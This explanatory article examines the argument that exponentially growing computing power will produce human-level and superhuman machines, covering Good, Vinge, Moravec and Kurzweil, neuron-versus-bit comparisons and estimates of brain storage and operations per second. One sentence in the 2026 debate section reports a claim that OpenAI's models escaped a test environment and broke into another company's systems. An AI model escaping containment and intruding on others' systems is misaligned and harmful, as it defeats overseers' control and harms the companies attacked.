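# Arguments against the Singularity: does growing computing power lead to human-level and superhuman minds?

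## What is the argument from computing power to a singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world faster than people can foresee or control. The best-known argument for expecting one is that computing power grows exponentially, so machines will match the human mind within a few decades and exceed it soon afterwards. This argument from computing power took shape between the 1960s and 2001 in the writings of the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its critics include the novelist Charlie Stross, who published "Three arguments against the singularity" in 2011.

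### How the argument arose

The final step of the argument is the oldest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

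Good still had to explain how to get from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence, and he did so by comparing costs. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier way to make human brains. Good conceded that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would not repay the expense, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Good (1962) had already suggested something similar. Going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the expense many times, but a small percentage more would buy a "baby Newton". Good presented these claims only as guesses about how intelligence scales with size.

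In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for the accelerating progress of technology in general, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded. Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence could arise: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on hardware's steady improvement.

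Vinge used an analogy to explain why he expected a break with the past. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, in which changes are tested on living bodies. Humans can test ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such tests much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals.

### Brains and computers on one scale

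Comparing a computer's power with a brain's requires a measure that applies to both. A computer's speed is easy to measure. Digital computers store and process everything as bits, the smallest units of information, each of which has one of two values, usually written 0 and 1. Moravec measured computers' speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. AI engineers now more often use FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a computer does per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly, because one instruction may do more or less than one arithmetic operation.

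Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, described what robot vision programs can do at different computing speeds. A program running at 1 MIPS can track a white line. At 10 MIPS it can follow a complex grey patch, and at 100 MIPS it can follow a road.

The computing power of a brain is harder to estimate. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when they excite it enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre. A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences another. The strength of that influence can change, and Moravec thought these strengths hold most of the brain's memory. He estimated that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To estimate its computing power, he compared the retina with vision programs that do similar work, then scaled up by size to get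 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Kurzweil multiplied the number of connections by an assumed speed and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

### The law of accelerating returns

Most people know the growth of hardware as Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. In its narrow sense, the law is the observation that the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, doubles about every two years. The argument from computing power instead uses price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, called both of them Moore's law, but by 2001 he had separated them. The distinction matters because price-performance can keep improving by other means even if transistors stop shrinking.

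Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technological progress speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for making the next. Any one method follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits. By then another method has taken over. Kurzweil counted five methods in computing since 1890 (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits) and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

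Kurzweil also gave a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a unit of money buys and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *aW*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power available, d*W*/d*t* = *bV*. Together, these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, which means it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases over time, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth.

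The conclusion depends on the first assumption, that computing power (*V*) rises in proportion to knowledge (*W*). If knowledge had to quadruple for computing power to double, so that *V* rose with the square root of *W*, the same model with constant spending would give only linear growth in computing power. Kurzweil thought proportionality was a cautious choice, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects, and he pointed to 49 machines from across the twentieth century whose price-performance had doubled at ever shorter intervals. The record supports him for that century, but it cannot establish that later improvements will come as easily.

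### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the reasoning is this:

1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
2. The capacity of the human brain is a finite amount of computing.
3. Affordable hardware will therefore match the brain by a date that forecasters can estimate.
4. Given the hardware, the software will follow, through machine learning, study of the brain or uploading.
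5. Human-level machines will soon lead to superhuman ones.

Here, a human-level machine means one that performs the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as people do, whether or not it works like a brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same argument. He estimated the brain's processing power and when hardware would equal it, then considered the software, and concluded that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

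Premise 3 follows from the first two by arithmetic, and even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power delays the result by only a decade or two. Moravec expected machines costing around $1,000 to match the brain in the 2020s, and Kurzweil expected them in about 2023. If either had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, computers would need ten more doublings, which would take ten years if price-performance doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two. Kurzweil could therefore say that errors of several orders of magnitude hardly mattered. Vinge took the worry more seriously. He reported that a minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, which could leave the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short, or about 33 doublings. He feared that hardware would level off before completing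 those doublings, in which case the singularity might never come.

The argument depends on Premise 4 more than its simplest versions suggest. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) describes the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power", which makes hardware sound sufficient. But Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and Vinge expected so many false starts with the software that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

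Learning is the most direct of the three routes to the software. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, example after example, until it does a task well. Running it means using the trained model on new inputs. Moravec saw separating the two as an advantage over animals, since every animal has to learn for itself, whereas a factory could train one program on a very large computer and copy the result into any number of modest robots. The distinction also exposes a gap in the argument. Estimates of the brain's capacity are in operations per second, so they bear on what it takes to run a human-level machine. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, and the brain's speed does not by itself determine how large that total must be.

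The other two routes depend on studying the brain. Researchers might work out the brain's methods and program those, without copying anyone in particular. Or they might make a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at some level of detail. They could start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Mind uploading is the proposal to use emulation to transfer or copy a particular person's mind to a computer.

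Two separate arguments support premise 5. The first is Good's loop of machines designing better machines. The second, from Kurzweil, doesn't depend on self-improvement. He argued that a machine with human abilities would "necessarily soar past" the human level because it would also have a computer's speed and exact memory, and could pass on what it had learned in seconds by sending a copy. A person who has learned French can't transfer that knowledge to a friend this way.

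### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say the singularity is coming, or has come, may mean that machines will match humans at tasks, that machines will have minds like ours, or that progress will escape human control. The evidence for each claim is different.

Anyone can check, task by task, whether machines match humans. Moravec pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

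Whether a machine that can do what people do also has a mind is a separate question. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov spoke of an "alien intelligence", while its builders denied that it had any intelligence. Moravec sided with Kasparov, and thought it would be self-evident that machines had minds once they matched people at even the abilities hardest to automate. Kurzweil was more careful, and accepted that a machine's claim to be conscious would not settle whether it was.

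Machines could match people at everything without setting off runaway progress, if each further improvement proved harder than the one before. Runaway progress could also, in principle, start with a machine that was superb at designing AI systems but poor at conversation.

The confusion mattered when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took the remark to mean that AI could now improve itself. The capabilities behind such talk were real. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* cites measurements by the nonprofit METR of the longest tasks that AI agents complete at least half the time. In March 2024, these tasks would have taken a human expert about four minutes. By early 2026, they would have taken roughly twelve hours.

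Most of the experts whose reactions Shivam collected still rejected the remark, especially on the third claim. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Stuart Russell of Berkeley doubted that Altman believed his own remark, since Altman had recently given March 2028 as the date by which AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in systems that still could not learn continually from experience. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman because days earlier OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

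The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a more basic objection from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney. They wrote that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, and that people imagine a mind at work because the machines produce fluent text. This is a reason not to infer minds from performance, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines will outdo people at one task after another, since that forecast doesn't assume a single ladder. The debate continued in November, when Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) set out six views of the singularity, with Altman and Kurzweil among the contributors.

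### Where the objections strike

The first objections are to premise 2, that the brain has a finite capacity. Some critics argue that neurons are too unlike bits for any comparison between brains and computers to mean much. Others accept the comparison but point out that there is no agreed figure for the brain's operations per second, which also makes the date in premise 3 uncertain. Doubts about whether chips can keep getting cheaper and faster apply to premise 1.

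Even if this objection succeeded completely, the argument's defenders would have a reply. Good himself suggested that the brain may perform far more operations than a machine built of reliable parts would need, because it has to compensate for unreliable neurons. A human-level machine might then arrive earlier than estimates of the brain's capacity imply, or be built in a way that doesn't depend on matching that capacity.

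One objection to premise 4 is that no amount of hardware provides the necessary software by itself. Stross also argues that nobody would want a human-like mind in a machine, which challenges the premise's unstated assumption that whoever can build such a mind will. Vinge thought competition guaranteed that someone would, because the economic and military advantage of each advance would defeat any law or custom against it. Critics of premise 5 accept that machines could reach human-level intelligence but deny that a runaway increase in intelligence would follow.

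Objections to scanning and running a brain again challenge premise 4, but they rule out only the uploading route and leave learning open. Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious, or would be the same person, does not affect any of the five premises. It determines whether anyone could hope to survive by being uploaded. Kurzweil was torn about that prospect. He imagined a copy of his mind waking up in a machine, sure that it was Ray Kurzweil, while the original looked on and disagreed.

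## Can a neuron be compared with a bit?

Premise 2 of the argument from computing power treats the human brain's capacity as a finite amount of computing. The simplest way to picture this is to treat each neuron as a switch that is either on or off, like a bit in a computer. Critics object that neurons are nothing like switches. They are largely right about the biology, and the scientists who first made the comparison knew about some of the differences. It is less clear whether these differences make the brain's capacity impossible to measure or only raise the estimate of it.

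### Why neurons looked like switches

A neuron either sends a spike or does not, and a stronger stimulus does not produce a bigger spike. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist McCulloch and the logician Pitts described this all-or-nothing behaviour mathematically by treating each spike as a statement that is either true or false. They assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same time, wherever they are on the cell. They also assumed that one active inhibitory synapse always prevents firing, that the only significant delays occur at synapses, and that the network's structure never changes.

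Under these assumptions, neurons work as logic gates. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if either is enough. An inhibitory synapse supplies "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical formulas can describe every network without loops, and that every formula in a large class has a matching network. They also proved that several of their assumptions made no difference to what networks as a whole could do. For example, if inhibition only raises a neuron's threshold, a network of the original kind can still give the same results, though perhaps not in the same time.

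McCulloch and Pitts warned that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation, because they believed that the thresholds of real neurons vary continuously with electrical and chemical conditions.

Fifteen years later, von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, made the comparison with bits explicit by saying that a pulse could stand for the binary digit 1 and its absence for 0. He also estimated the size of human memory, assuming that each of 10^10 neurons takes in about 14 bits per second, that the brain never truly erases anything, and that a life lasts 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds. These figures give a total of 2.8 × 10^20 bits.

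Von Neumann soon qualified the comparison. He thought a neuron might respond to where on its surface pulses arrive as well as to how many there are. If so, synapses should be counted instead of neurons, which would raise the total by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. He also noted that nerves signal the intensity of a stimulus by the frequency of their pulses, which is accurate to only two or three decimal digits, while a computer doing long calculations needs ten or twelve. In exchange for this lower precision, the brain gains reliability, because losing one pulse hardly changes a frequency, while losing one digit can make a number meaningless. He therefore described the brain's notation as statistical, not digital.

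### What the comparison leaves out

A spike is all-or-nothing, but its timing can vary continuously. McCulloch noted that pulses from several cells usually have to arrive within one or two tenths of a millisecond of one another to excite a neuron. Timing also greatly affects how much information a neuron can send. McCulloch's figure for typical activity was 20 spikes per second on average. If only the number of spikes in each second matters, and that number varies at random, a neuron firing at this rate can send about 4 bits per second. If each millisecond is a separate slot that may or may not contain a spike, the same neuron can send up to about 140 bits per second. The right figure depends on how precisely the receiving cells respond to timing.

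The simple picture also treats all excitatory synapses as equally strong, although real ones differ. This is easy to fix, and designers of artificial neural networks did so long ago. A unit in such a network multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, pose the more serious challenge to the comparison. The simple picture treats them as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

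The standard test of whether dendrites do more than this is a logical operation called exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. A single threshold unit cannot compute it. Suppose the unit fires when *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* reaches a threshold *θ*, where *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so *θ* must be above zero. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be at least *θ*. But then both inputs together give at least 2*θ*, so the unit fires when it should not. Threshold units can therefore compute exclusive-or only as a network.

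Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a property of human dendrites that overcomes this limit. In slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours, they placed one electrode on a neuron's cell body and another on its dendrite. Current injected into the dendrite set off local electrical pulses carried by calcium. These pulses were largest when the current just reached the threshold and shrank as it increased. At about 40 per cent above the threshold, a typical pulse was little more than a third of its full size.

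A response that rises to a peak and then falls as input increases can compute exclusive-or, because one input reaches the peak and two inputs overshoot it. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this in a computer model of the neuron, with 25 excitatory synapses for each of the two inputs, but not in a living cell. In the tissue, dendritic pulses triggered spikes at the cell body in only 17 of 37 neurons. Of 12 neurons in which repeated pulses triggered spikes, 4 fired less when the current into the dendrite increased. Matthew Larkum, whose laboratory ran the experiments, said in a release carried by ECN Berlin that researchers still lacked information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

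*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) extended the idea, again in simulation. In its models of three human neurons, either input alone made the cell fire. Both inputs together held the dendrite at a high voltage, which spread to the cell body and blocked its spikes. With randomly timed inputs, this pattern appeared in at least 18 of every 20 runs, but it never appeared when all the synapses of an input were active at once. The result makes it more plausible that a whole neuron, and not just a branch of it, can compute exclusive-or. Whether neurons do so in a working brain depends on the timing of their inputs, and Li and colleagues say the idea still needs a direct test in living cells.

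### How many artificial neurons make one real one?

Exclusive-or is only one operation, and in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London looked for a more general measure of a neuron's complexity. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. They measured the neuron's complexity by the size of the network needed to imitate it accurately.

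The three researchers first tried the method on a textbook model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (one between the input and the output) was enough. The detailed neuron needed seven layers with 128 channels each, and that network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gave a range of five to eight layers. ELSC, the research centre where the three work, put the total at 600 to 900 artificial neurons in its *In the Spotlight*.

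Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that pass more current when the voltage around them is already high. They let neighbouring synapses strengthen one another's effects. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

This is good evidence that the detailed neuron does more than a threshold unit, but weaker evidence that each real neuron does the work of several hundred artificial ones in a brain. The network imitated a simulation of a rat neuron under random input, and the brain may never use much of what the neuron can do. The method also measures how hard it is to translate one kind of mechanism into another. A network trained to predict a swinging pendulum might need many units too, even though one short equation describes the pendulum.

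Other work suggests that the answer depends on how much accuracy the rest of the brain requires. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting a pyramidal neuron's output took a network of at least two layers. Studies of that period tried to predict average firing rates, which is much easier than predicting the timing of each spike. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) found that two layers worked well even for predicting voltage from moment to moment. In a simulated neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, a two-layer model explained 96 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body, and deep networks did no better.

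The missing 4 per cent may still matter. The two-layer model poorly predicted small, brief voltage jumps caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites, and Kim and colleagues found that these jumps strongly influenced exactly when the neuron fired. A neuron is roughly a small two-layer network if the brain relies mainly on average firing rates, but the simple models leave out an important effect if it relies on the timing of individual spikes.

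Evidence conflicts on whether human neurons are more complicated than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviewed simulations in which artificial networks of every depth imitated human cells less well than rat cells. In other simulations, a human neuron's dendrites could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes (local pulses driven by NMDA receptors) at once, compared with 14 in a rat's. But in experiments on real tissue, reported in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, human neurons produced NMDA spikes much less readily than rodent neurons. A human neuron may therefore be able to produce more NMDA spikes at once but produce them less often.

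### Chemicals and other cells

How a neuron responds to its inputs also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that often act across a whole circuit at once. *From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) draws on decades of research into a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Biologists know how these neurons connect, but the same circuit produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators, so a list of neurons and connections does not determine what a circuit will do.

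Glial cells, which are about as numerous in the human brain as neurons, can affect behaviour too. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu and colleagues (2019) put zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. As the failures continued, calcium built up in certain glial cells, and the fish then stopped trying. When the experimenters disabled those cells, the fish were less likely to give up.

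These findings matter less to the argument from computing power than they may seem to. Neuromodulators and glial cells mostly act over seconds or longer, whereas spikes take about a millisecond. A simulation could therefore update them far less often than spikes, so including them might add little computation. They are a bigger problem for reproducing a particular brain, because they would also have to be measured.

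### How much can a brain store?

The word "bit" can also mean a unit of information, which can be used to describe the brain even if no part of it is a switch. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. A synapse whose strength could take any of 16 distinguishable values could store 4 bits, even if the strength varied smoothly.

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used this definition to estimate how much information a synapse stores. The researchers reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for places where one neuron's output fibre formed two synapses on the same dendrite of another. Both synapses had been exposed to the same activity on either side, so any difference between them would show how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.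 The researchers could not measure strength directly, so they measured the size of the small bump on the dendrite where each synapse sits, which correlates closely with it.

The bumps in each pair were almost the same size, although sizes varied enormously across the sample. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range could include at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse. They added that because synapses transmit so unreliably, such precision would require averaging activity over several minutes.

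Later measurements gave similar or lower figures. In *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018) examined another part of the hippocampus and found 2.7 bits per synapse, which rose to 3.7 bits after they stimulated the tissue to strengthen its synapses. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat and colleagues (2024) analysed the original region with a different method and found between 4.1 and 4.59 bits.

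At 4.7 bits per synapse, a human brain with Moravec's 100 trillion synapses would store 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reported estimates of 10^13 to 10^15 synapses in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, so the total could be ten times smaller or larger. The calculation also assumes that synapses throughout the human brain resemble those in a rat's hippocampus, and that each varies independently of the others.

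Even then, the total covers only the strengths of the synapses, not which neurons they connect. If a synapse could link to any of 100 billion neurons, identifying the right one would take about 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as recording the synapse's strength. Most connections are local, so a real description of a brain's wiring could be shorter, but it could still easily take more bits than the synaptic strengths that researchers usually count.

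### How much do people remember?

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory tests, rather than the brain's parts, to estimate how much learned information people can show they have retained. The tests covered material such as text and pictures. The further people score above chance, the more bits they must have retained. For example, choosing correctly between a picture seen before and a new one takes one bit.

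People took in roughly one or two bits per second in such tests. Landauer combined these rates with measurements of forgetting, and checked the result against estimates of how much knowledge adults need for what they do. His estimates were all around 10^9 bits, or about 125 megabytes. The figure calculated from synapses, 4.7 × 10^14 bits, is nearly half a million times larger.

Part of this gap comes from the method. Someone can recognise a picture by remembering one distinctive detail, so a recognition test may measure only a fraction of what the brain has stored. Tests of text and pictures also reveal little about skills such as walking or recognising a voice. But Landauer thought the gap might be real and useful. He speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more storage hardware than its contents need.

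### The dispute over ten bits per second

In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) made a similar comparison for the speed of behaviour. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. English text is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Other skills gave similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion who solved the cube blindfolded memorised its arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second.

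Zheng and Meister contrasted these rates with their estimate that the senses gather roughly 10^9 bits per second. They asked why a brain with billions of neurons produces so little, and why people seem able to pursue only one train of thought at a time.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the figure reflects deliberate choices and leaves out most of what the nervous system does to control the body. While someone types, the brain also has to coordinate the fingers, hold the body upright and correct small errors. Zheng and Meister's calculation counts these movements only if they change which key the typist presses.

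That exclusion is reasonable for measuring how quickly a person can make decisions or communicate, but it makes the figure unsuitable as a measure of how much computing the brain does. A chess computer may examine millions of positions before it chooses one of about 30 legal moves. The choice conveys at most about 5 bits, which does not reflect how much computing the machine did to make it.

These figures all use the same unit but measure different things. To put them side by side, the table converts Zheng and Meister's rate into a total for a 60-year life, as von Neumann did with his own rate.

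| What the figure measures | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Everything the neurons take in over 60 years, with nothing lost (von Neumann) | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| The strengths of all the synapses (based on Bartol and colleagues) | about 5 × 10^14 |
| Deliberate behaviour over 60 years (based on Zheng and Meister) | about 2 × 10^10 |
| Learned information that adults can show they have kept (Landauer) | about 10^9 |

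The largest and smallest estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^11, but they measure different things and so do not contradict each other. Similarly, a laptop's total internet traffic, the size of its disk and the length of the documents on it are all different amounts of information, and none of them gives its processing speed. Someone forecasting when computers will match the brain therefore cannot use Landauer's figure to conclude that a phone has enough computing power to be a person, or von Neumann's to conclude that no machine ever will.

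### Does the detail matter?

Defenders of the argument from computing power can reasonably answer the biological objections by pointing out that a complicated part may do a simple job. An accurate physical model of a transistor takes many equations, since its current varies continuously with voltage and temperature. But in a digital chip the transistor acts as a switch, so a program can reproduce the chip's calculations while ignoring nearly all of the physics. Von Neumann allowed for the same possibility in neurons when he wrote that their complexities might "play no useful functional role at all".

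One simulation shows how this could be true of a cortical neuron. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev trained a detailed model of a rat neuron to act as a perceptron, a simple artificial unit that sorts patterns into two classes by adding up weighted inputs. Segev also helped to show how large a network it takes to imitate such a neuron. The model learned the task about as well as a perceptron, although it did somewhat worse when all the inputs arrived on its most distant branches. The extra machinery in its dendrites did not stop it from doing this simple job, but brought no obvious benefit either.

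Complicated neurons raise the amount of computing needed without putting it out of reach, as long as computers can approximate what a neuron does. A few threshold units can together compute exclusive-or, and a few hundred artificial neurons can closely imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron. Even a thousandfold increase in the computing needed would delay the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil by only a decade or two, provided that hardware kept improving.

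Transistors behave as switches in a chip because engineers design the chip so that small physical variations do not affect the result, but evolution has no reason to separate physics from computation in this way. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The resulting circuit worked, but it depended on some cells that had no wired path to the output. These cells apparently influenced the output through physical side effects that a circuit diagram would omit. Brains could contain many such dependencies, and the analogy with transistors is not enough to rule them out.

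In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), the science journalist John Horgan argued that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which patterns of spikes represent perceptions, memories and decisions. The code might depend on firing rates, on exact timing or on patterns across many neurons, and it might differ between brain areas or even between people. Without knowing it, Horgan argued, researchers cannot say how much information the brain processes, let alone reproduce a mind. The earlier calculation supports his point about information, since the same spikes could carry 4 or 140 bits per second depending on the code.

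Researchers can read some of the brain's signals without fully knowing its code. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. They trained a network to turn her neural activity into text as she tried to talk, and it reached 62 words per minute. This shows that rather coarse measurements of neural activity can reveal what someone is trying to say, though not how the brain composed the sentence. Horgan's objection therefore still counts against plans to copy the brain's methods. It counts much less against machines that learn from data, because their designers do not need to know how brains represent anything.

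Working out the brain's methods may also be harder than the growing amount of data suggests. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as behaviours and the transistors as neurons.

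In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled each of a processor's transistors in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three video games used in the test. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These performed basic operations that the other games happened not to need, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but it did not show them how the processor works.

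Brains and microprocessors differ, so methods that fail on one may succeed on the other. For example, removing a single transistor can crash a chip, while a brain routinely survives the death of a neuron. But the experiment weakens confident claims on both sides about which biological details matter. If these methods cannot identify the important features of a chip with a few thousand parts, they are unlikely to show whether thought depends on a dendrite's calcium pulses.

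The simulated chip still ran the games correctly. Enthusiasts had built the simulation by photographing the chip and tracing its wiring, without first having to explain how the processor played Donkey Kong. Copying a system can therefore work even when analysis fails to explain it. But the enthusiasts already knew that they could treat each transistor as a switch, and nobody has equivalent knowledge about the parts of a brain.

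## How many operations per second does a brain perform?

To forecast when computers would match the brain, Moravec and Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers infer it from the work that parts of the brain do, how often neurons signal, or how much energy the brain uses. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Some of this range reflects uncertainty about biology, such as the average rate at which neurons fire, but far more comes from disagreement about what a computer would have to reproduce.

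The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith surveyed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. He warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

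### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few parts of the nervous system whose function researchers broadly understand. Moravec based his estimate on it partly for that reason, as he explained in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998).

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals differences in light, over space or over time, in one patch of the image. Moravec therefore credited the retina with a million detections of edges or motion per image, at about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, which gives:

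1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He took the whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his figure for the retina by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate comes to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that use any method that works to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

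Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. He rated Deep Blue's specialised chips at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and Deep Blue played at about Kasparov's level. This fits his estimate if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so someone who believed the brain was a thousand times more powerful than Moravec did could explain the same result by assuming a lower efficiency.

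Nine years earlier, Merkle (1989) had made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. He assumed that the retina's output cells repeat their work 100 times per second rather than 10, so his estimate of the retina's speed was ten times Moravec's. He then scaled up by the number of nerve cells, which made the brain only 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's work, but the agreement owes something to luck, because his higher estimate for the retina and his smaller scaling factor partly cancel out.

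Carlsmith found that the scaling factor from retina to brain ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates the path of moving objects, adjusts to huge changes in brightness and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

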